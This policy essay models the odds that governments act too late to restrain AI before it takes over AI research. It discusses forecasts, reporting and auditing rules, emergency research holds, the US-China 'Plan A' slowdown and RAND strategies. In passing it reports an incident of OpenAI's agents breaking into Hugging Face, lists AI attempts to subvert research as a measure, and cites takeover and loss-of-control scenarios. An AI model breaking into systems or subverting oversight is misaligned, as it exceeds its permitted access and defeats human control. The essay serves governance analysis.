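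The five authors work closely together, so their estimates could share the same errors. But they recommend Plan A and still give it at most a 15% chance, so their estimates don't obviously reflect wishful thinking. Their estimate for a looser version of the question is slightly higher. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a July interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%.

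After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20%. The host of a Lawfare podcast read out the new odds on August 3, less than four weeks after *AI 2040* came out. Plan A, the plan Kokotajlo wants, gained only 3 points, so most of the 10 points Plan D lost must have gone to other outcomes. Kokotajlo also told the host he was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development.

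Plan D also covers governments that would have slowed AI down but took too long, as well as governments that decided to race, though people might want to distinguish the two. Both are late under the definition used here because neither constrains AI before decisive capability, but a president who chose to race would say the government acted on time and did what it meant to do.

A prediction market could easily settle questions about nationalization, licensing or a national AI project, since newspapers would report whether each had happened, but the answers wouldn't show whether the government acted too late. A government can nationalize a company to speed it up. A licensing law can pass a year after it would have mattered, and a timely pause might not involve any change of ownership. A better question would be whether a specific binding limit on AI research will take effect before AI reaches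 some agreed level.

### A model with two uncertain lengths of time

Without a direct forecast, we can estimate one from stated assumptions. Let *W* be the warning window and *R* the response delay, both in months. Suppose each has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution is suitable because lengths of time can't be negative, and people tend to misjudge them by a factor of two or three rather than by a fixed number of months.

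These inputs are illustrative. The median response delay is 18 months, as in the earlier example of the inspectors, though past emergencies would support much shorter or much longer delays. Both logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8, so each true length has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.2 of its median. For the response delay, that means between 8 and 40 months.

A government is late when *R* is greater than *W*, which is the same as saying that *ln R − ln W* is above zero. If the two logarithms vary together in the usual bell-curve way, their difference also follows a bell curve, so

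*P(R > W) = Φ( ln(R₀/W₀) / (s × √(2(1 − ρ))) )*

Here *R₀* and *W₀* are the medians, *s* is 0.8, and *ρ* is the correlation between the logarithms of the window and the delay, which is zero if the two are independent. *Φ* gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number.

If the median window is 12 months and there is no correlation, the chance of being late is 64%. The natural logarithm of 18/12 is 0.405, and 0.8 times the square root of 2 is 1.131. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.358, and 64% of a standard bell curve lies below that value.

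| Median warning window | Correlation −0.5 | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 79% | 83% | 92% |
| 12 months | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| 36 months | 31% | 27% | 19% |

If the time a government has to act is uncorrelated with the time it needs, a government that typically has twice as long as it needs is still late in more than a quarter of cases. One that typically has a third of the time it needs acts soon enough in about one case in six.

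The window and the delay could be correlated positively or negatively. Sudden progress might frighten officials into hurrying, while gradual progress lets them put things off, so short windows would go with short delays. But a secretive company can shorten the window by hiding the first sign and lengthen the delay by making the evidence hard to check. If the window and the delay rise and fall together, their ratio varies less, so the one with the longer median will more often be the longer of the two. This makes government more likely to act in time if the median window is longer than the median delay, and less likely if it is shorter. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, but the direction of the correlation matters less than the medians do.

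The model so far also assumes that the government will restrain AI eventually. If there is some chance *n* that it never will, the total chance of being late is

*n + (1 − n) × P(R > W)*

If *n* is 25%, the chance that government acts too late rises from 64% to 73% in the independent 12-month case and from 27% to 45% in the 36-month case. The 36-month figure rises more because extra time doesn't help if the government has decided to race.

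### Where the answer is most sensitive

The chance that government acts too late can double depending on what counts as the first usable sign, even if AI moves at the same speed. In the middle case from the estimates of AI's speed, the window was 29 months if that sign came a year before AI took over all AI research, and 11 months if it came six months after. With those windows as medians, the same 18-month delay and no correlation, the chance of being late is 34% with the early sign and 67% with the late one.

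A later sign is usually clearer, so officials might respond to it faster. If that halved the median delay to nine months, the chance of acting too late would fall from 67% to 43%, still above the 34% for the earlier, less clear sign. The delay would have to fall to about seven months to match that 34%.

The standard for an effective response matters even more, and people who expect the same actions from Washington can disagree completely about whether it will be late. With a 12-month window, if any binding order about AI counts, including the June 2026 order to Anthropic, the median delay might be three months and the government would be late 11% of the time. If nothing short of a verified agreement with China counts, the median might be four years and the government would be late 89% of the time.

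The June order doesn't meet the standard used here, because it didn't restrict the company's research. A rule like the one in Plan C+ would meet it. But a two-month slowdown could give two more months of warning that nobody uses, so a government could meet the standard without changing the outcome.

Preparation makes government less likely to act too late by shortening its response delay. The medians enter the formula only as a ratio, so halving the delay lowers the chance of being late as much as doubling the window does. With a median window of 12 months, cutting the median delay from 18 months to nine lowers that chance from 64% to 40%. Officials can make that cut without slowing any company down. There is little sign that they have done so, since nobody in Washington has named a threshold that would trigger action or an official who would have to take it.

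### How far to trust the capability forecasts

The best recent check on AI forecasts suggests that most people expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's own March 2025 estimate of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued was also too low.

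The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic about timing. Todd suggests that if they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Officials often discount what these executives say because they have something to sell. This record justifies allowing up to three times as long as the executives predict, but not ignoring them.

Eighteen months is a short test, and progress sped up during that period, which favors forecasters who expected fast progress. At least one well-known set of predictions still overestimated the pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities forecast in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With data up to July 2026, the figure was closer to 75%. The scenario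 had predicted, for example, that AI would reach 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the top score was 74.5%, as Hamamoto notes.

A forecast can also be wrong about when AI capabilities will arrive but right about the length of the warning window. If the first sign and decisive capability both arrive a year earlier than expected, the window is just as long, but the government has a year less to prepare before it opens. The window is shorter than expected when a forecast underestimates the speed of progress between those two points, as the AI Futures Project did in 2026.

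According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That speed-up put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The team had expected faster progress on benchmarks than occurred, but it had underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress.

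Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research had been the end of 2028. On November 10, all the update's authors said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

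Lifland and colleagues estimated this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, meaning its judgment about which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its work is automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its full model that matched the new acceleration, the median was February 2027. These methods are less independent than they seem, because several of them start from the same METR report or from Anthropic's own numbers. If METR overestimated the speed-up, or if the speed-up was a one-off, several of these dates would move later together.

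Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, long a leading proponent of gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain.

But the forecasts have been unstable. Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when he started writing *AI 2027*, 2028 when it came out and 2030 toward the end of 2025, as he told Lawfare. By August 2026 it was back to 2028. The milestones behind these dates aren't all the same, but changes this large are a reason to keep the spread in the model wide. Raising the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2, with no correlation, moves every probability toward 50%. The six-month case falls from 83% to 74%, and the 36-month case rises from 27% to 34%.

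### With the dates forecasters now expect

Suppose METR's November assessment was the first usable sign and AI takes over AI research about a year later, near the end of 2027. If software is by then improving twice as fast as before, decisive capability arrives about four months later in the fast case and ten months later in the middle case. The median window between the first usable sign and decisive capability is therefore 16 to 22 months. If the government's median delay is 18 months and there is no correlation between the delay and the window, the government is late 54% of the time with the shorter window and 43% with the longer one.

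Adding a 20–30% chance that the government never restrains AI, the range of Kokotajlo's odds for Plan D before and after the break-in, brings the total to 54–68%. The true total on these inputs is a little lower, because this counts twice the cases in Plan D where officials would have acted if they had had longer. The total would also be smaller for someone who uses a longer window because they think decisive capability needs robots or new weapons, and much larger for someone who doubts that Washington could constrain a leading lab within three years.

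The new dates also cast doubt on the odds *AI 2040* gave in July. In its scenario, the United States chooses among the plans in 2029, after a presidential election. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a president who took office in January 2029 and proposed Plan A that spring would probably be too late. So either governments will have to choose during the current US administration, or Plan A is less likely than *AI 2040* estimated. An obvious acceleration in AI progress could make an early choice more likely, and a good forecast would weigh that against the lost time.

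### Nobody has a record on the politics

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress with what AI has since done. There is no comparable record for forecasts of how governments will respond to AI. Those forecasts are few and often vague, and most concern a single country that will face the decision once. Aschenbrenner's predictions of when Washington will act are among the more specific, but most of his dates haven't arrived yet.

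Superforecasters have a good record on geopolitics, but any who expect AI to improve slowly will also expect governments to have little to react to. Their forecasts could be wrong even if their political judgment is excellent, because they would be predicting how officials respond to a much weaker technology.

Kokotajlo's August revision shows how easily these numbers change. In response to a single incident, he moved a third of his probability away from Plan D within weeks. Over the next four months, the White House responded with voluntary commitments and did not limit research. That is closer to what one would expect under Plan D, though it is too early to say he was wrong to revise.

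A forecasting record would have to start with smaller questions that resolve soon. The White House task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Forecasters could predict now whether it will recommend any binding limit on using AI for AI research, and whether any such limit will be in force by the end of 2027.

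## What would let a government act in time, and would that lead to better outcomes?

A government can most easily act in time by shortening its response delay before an emergency begins. Standard reports, agreed thresholds and legal powers already in place would probably help more than any pause an AI company has announced. But acting in time wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because officials could use the time to race or to put a few people in charge of superintelligence.

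In the earlier example, the government took eighteen months from the first sign to get inspectors into the data centers. Preparation could halve that by cutting noticing from four months to one, understanding from five to three, deciding from four to two, and getting the inspectors in from five to three.

### Noticing and understanding sooner

No existing law clearly requires companies to report how fast their AI research is going, so a standard report is the obvious first step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this. It describes four as promising for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes research decisions, its attempts to subvert research, how a company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

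The last two measures are fairly easy to collect. If a company moves chips from other work to running its own AI researchers, officials would see the change in how it divides its computing power. The spending share is harder to interpret. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, computing's share is 75%. If that rises to 95%, AI may have replaced many of the staff, or the company may only have bought more chips for a bigger training run. The paper therefore recommends using several measures together.

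Reports would take companies some staff time to prepare, and the commercial secrets in them could leak. Governments could reduce that risk by collecting only industry-wide totals, but then officials might miss a single company that was getting far ahead of the rest.

The main weakness of the fourteen measures is that nobody has said which values should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism of them and of the figures Anthropic publishes about its own research. It adds that none of Anthropic's figures measure whether staff still understand the work AI does for them.

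Auditors inside the company could help with that. Chan and colleagues, in the later paper on intelligence explosions, suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before a company starts using them internally, or work inside some companies to audit or supervise research. They compare these evaluators to nuclear inspectors and to the federal office that supervises national banks. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of his five principles for AI legislation calls for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

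An embedded auditor could explain a strange number in days, while an outside analyst might spend months asking for the data. But qualified people are scarce, and those who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does. Federal examiners worked inside the largest national banks before 2008 and did not prevent the financial crisis.

Employees can alert the government when a company's reports are false and auditors miss something. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025. These protections cost the government little. However, a law that covers only reports of crimes or immediate dangers might not protect an engineer who reveals that research has tripled in speed. Requiring companies to report their research speed would partly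 solve this problem, because the engineer could then disclose that the company had given the government a false figure.

### Deciding before the emergency

A threshold agreed in advance, such as a threefold speed-up in AI research, could automatically trigger a temporary hold on the research, which a named official could lift. The research would then pause while officials were undecided, whereas under ordinary rules it continues.

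Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Amodei's principles include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The main harm would come from false alarms, since a hold could stop useful work for weeks. The main weakness of such limits is that the speed-up is hard to measure. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's recent speed-up gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so lawyers could spend months disputing whether the company had crossed a threshold of two. A law could avoid this delay by letting the auditor's decision stand for the first few weeks and allowing an appeal afterward.

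An emergency plan sets out in advance who does what once the threshold is crossed. Chan and colleagues want governments to maintain plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including a loss of control, and RAND also recommends "break-glass plans". A plan takes little effort to write, but one about AI can go out of date within months.

Exercises would help officials find out whether the plan works. Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. In 26 RAND games about economic disruption from AI, participants identified the capabilities and playbooks they would need (Sytsma 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*). Exercises mostly take up senior officials' time. They are of little use if nobody fixes the problems they expose, as happened after the 2019 pandemic exercise.

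### Making an order work

The President can already use the Defense Production Act and export controls against AI companies. But neither was written to pause research inside a company, and a judge might suspend an order to do so while the government argued its case. Congress could authorize a short pause, with a court hearing within two weeks and a fixed end date. Passing this law would take legislators time and political effort now. It would also give future presidents a new power they could abuse, so the court hearing is as important as the pause.

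A hold would be easier to order if it didn't shut down everything else. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data center operators and AI companies on ways to pause specific research workloads. Chatbots and hospital software could stay online while AI research stopped. But research would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because both run on the same kinds of chips and a company could disguise research as customer traffic. Officials would need a reliable record of normal use from before the emergency.

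Verification technology would let outsiders check what a data center's chips are doing. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

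Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one to two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants for organizations working on it. If full-scale work began in December 2026, the technology would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. The dates in the previous section put the middle of the range for decisive capability at about March to September 2028. So the research would have to start well before anyone agreed on a treaty.

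### Could the companies buy the time?

Anthropic has tried to gain some time itself. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

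In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and other companies haven't stopped. The delay could still be worth more than that if it produces a safer model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment.

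Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the wait applies to each new model and the lost progress compounds. They are still well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes pacing could provide, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

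The table applies these delays to the simple model from the previous section. It assumes that every leading company follows the waiting rule, that all the extra time falls within the warning window, and that the government will eventually restrain AI.

| Change | Chance of being late with a 16-month median window | With a 22-month median window |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a median response delay of 18 months | 54% | 43% |
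| One six-week training delay | 54% | 43% |
| 14-day wait before internal research use | 52% | 41% |
| 60-day wait | 46% | 37% |
| Response delay cut to nine months | 31% | 21% |
| 60-day wait and nine-month response delay | 24% | 17% |

Rivals may not join a long pause, so companies can probably help more by giving officials information that helps them respond sooner. They could let auditors in now, without waiting for a law to require it.

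Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to use the time. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country isn't enough. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal.

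### RAND's answer is to keep options open

RAND's 2026 strategy, Freedom of Action, is meant for a government that doesn't yet know how dangerous superintelligence will be. Besides monitoring, verification and emergency planning, the government would fund AI safety, prepare society for disruption, modernize its national security institutions and help citizens and companies respond, according to Clark's summary.

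RAND compares seven strategies. Three are based on the assumption that people can coexist with superintelligence. The United States could dominate its development, develop it jointly with other countries including China, or prepare society and rely on informal coordination. Two are meant to prevent superintelligence, either through a verified global moratorium or by halting American development and forcibly stopping everyone else's. The sixth would protect some human populations in remote, self-sufficient settlements if prevention fails. The seventh is the acceleration that Clark criticizes.

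The right choice depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether coexistence is possible, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one of them could gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's program. For example, a moratorium makes sense if coexistence looks impossible but agreement feasible. If agreement is also impossible, the only options left are coercion and survival.

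This is sensible advice for an administration that can't agree on what it believes. Most of the spending would be useful under several strategies, and none of it requires China's consent. But some options last longer than others. A moratorium gets much harder once dangerous model weights have spread, and suppression gets harder as the necessary hardware becomes smaller. A government that postpones the choice while keeping every option open could therefore still act too late.

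Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), gives even less weight to slowing AI. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of progress. These measures wouldn't end the response delay, since no company would have to slow down. But they could lengthen the warning window, because an AI company would need to be more capable to overpower a better-defended state.

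### Plan A is a verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China. In its Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's launch post.

Neither country has to trust the other. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Next they trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centers, which are easy to see. The paper estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centers that the other can inspect.

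AI companies keep operating, but they have to publish their AI research, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A ceiling on capabilities rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts, while large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment. Each country can also destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats it as a version of the sabotage threat that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

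Plan A would work only for a limited time. Plan A calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to hide, and treaties tend not to last. For example, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal less than three years after agreeing to it.

### The case against Plan A

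The most damaging objection is that the plan doesn't say how the two governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an episode in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. A country would want a better way to settle disputes before giving a rival the ability to cripple its economy.

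The essay also compares the threat with nuclear deterrence, which has fairly clear warning signs because radar can detect a missile launch. Recognizing a dangerous AI breakthrough would instead depend on the judgment of experts, who often disagree. A country that relied less on computing might even provoke the mutual destruction of chips to gain an advantage unrelated to AI safety.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even a loose arrangement would be better than what exists now. The last point is probably right. But Plan A mainly helps the two governments notice discoveries sooner. If they then take six months to decide what to do about a discovery that everyone can see and copy, they could still act too late.

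China might also see no need for a deal, because its leaders may not believe they are about to lose. The same essay estimates America's lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in robots, batteries, electricity and many other industries. Plan A accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but argues that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

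China's reaction to Amodei's September call for a worldwide slowdown was discouraging. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Plan A would give China equal inspection rights and a share in setting the limits, so this isn't quite a rejection of that plan. China had just updated its own framework on AI risks.

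Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, fears the state more than AI companies. He argues that governments were behind most of history's worst abuses, and that monitoring data centers would give them tools for repression. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the President can already commandeer a company or block its products, and that the government can see inside data centers if it wants to. Plan A would let the public and other countries see much of the same information.

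This answer is only partly convincing. A president who commandeers a company has to do it openly and may face a lawsuit, whereas equipment that reads data center traffic would be there every day. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calculates that the plan would guarantee 100,000 chips' worth of private AI use, with no stored records, which is about a millionth of the 100 billion chips' worth without that protection. A middle category with partial protection would add about a tenth of a percent. Plan A's author said that it would still work with much more private use. In that case, the plan should probably allow more, because privacy is one of the main reasons people give for opposing it.

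Alexander defends the rules on chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He recalls a Washington insider's complaint that when people in Silicon Valley hear about ordinary regulation, they claim that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. Alexander's argument is reasonable for tracking chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories, but it doesn't extend to reading what people type into an AI.

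Krier also objects to any grand plan, and prefers trial and error with special precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. Plan A replies that its extra ten years would allow far more trial and error than a race would. Which side is right depends mainly on the speed of takeoff. If AI takes decades to transform society, governments can adjust as they go, but if the change takes a year or two, they may get only one attempt.

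### What a government could do wrong in good time

Officials who act early could easily speed up the race, because if they believe AI is decisive, they also have a reason to build it first. They may classify the research, which would keep it from spies but also from outside experts who could find mistakes.

Government control could put too much power in the hands of a president or a small committee. Officials could favor one company by pausing only its competitors, or punish one that had refused to cooperate. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that conflict between the government and an AI company is realistic. The rules could also be bad. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress may push officials toward restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. This risk is more of a reason for government to prepare early than to stay out, since rules written in a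 panic will probably be worse.

Most of these dangers are greatest with a single national project like the one Aschenbrenner wants. Forethought's 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues against such a project. Merging the companies would end the race among them, but it might intensify the race with China, and the companies would no longer keep each other in check. Rivals might also try harder to steal from the single project, which could offset its better security.

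A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that Plan A could avoid nationalization. The reader argued that once politicians believe in superintelligence, they won't leave it to private companies, and that nationalization is a much simpler election promise than a treaty with China. Voters might want the companies nationalized even though the AI Futures Project doesn't.

In the 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership of AGI instead of centralizing it. One or more companies would develop AGI with shareholders from around the world, stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. Foreign investors would share in the profits, so their countries would have less reason to sabotage the project. This arrangement would also be quicker to set up than a new international organization, because companies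 and stock markets already exist.

But money would buy influence, and people without savings would get little of either. Bostrom's model also depends on investors believing that the host government won't seize the company. A government needs credible power to intervene if it wants to act in time, but the more credible that power is, the less safe foreign shareholders will feel. A temporary hold with a court hearing would frighten them less than nationalization, so it could be compatible with Bostrom's model if the limits on government power were clear.

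### Early or late, competent or not

The published scenarios suggest four broad outcomes.

| | Competent government | Incompetent government |
|---|---|---|
| Early | It has time to test measures and correct mistakes, as in the better ending of the Diplomacy scenario | It gains control and uses it to race, as in the Arms race scenario |
| Late | It limits the damage on poor terms, as when humanity survives but gives up three-quarters of space to misaligned AI | It panics or argues until events overtake it, as in the scenarios by Barak and Hobbhahn |

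Early and competent action is clearly best, but it is harder to say whether an incompetent government should act early or late. Acting early gives it more time to learn, provided that courts, voters and rival companies can still correct it. If it begins by merging the AI companies and classifying their work, it may remove those checks before anyone discovers that it made a mistake.

Suppose a competent government would lower the chance of catastrophe by *g* percentage points if it took some measure early, and an incompetent one would raise it by *h*. If *p* is the chance that the government is competent, early action is worthwhile when

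*p × g > (1 − p) × h*

or when *p* is greater than *h/(g + h)*. A reporting rule might do a little good or almost no harm. If *g* is 3 and *h* is 0.5, the rule is worth having when there is more than a 14% chance that the government is competent. Merging the leading labs could do much more in either direction. If *g* is 10 and *h* is 15, that chance has to exceed 60%. The numbers are invented, but someone who distrusts the government can reasonably support the reporting rule and oppose the merger.

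Competence also depends partly on timing. A government that hires specialists, reads companies' reports and tests its legal powers in 2027 will be more competent in 2028. If it waits until AI is doing most of the research, it will have to learn from whatever information the companies or their models provide.
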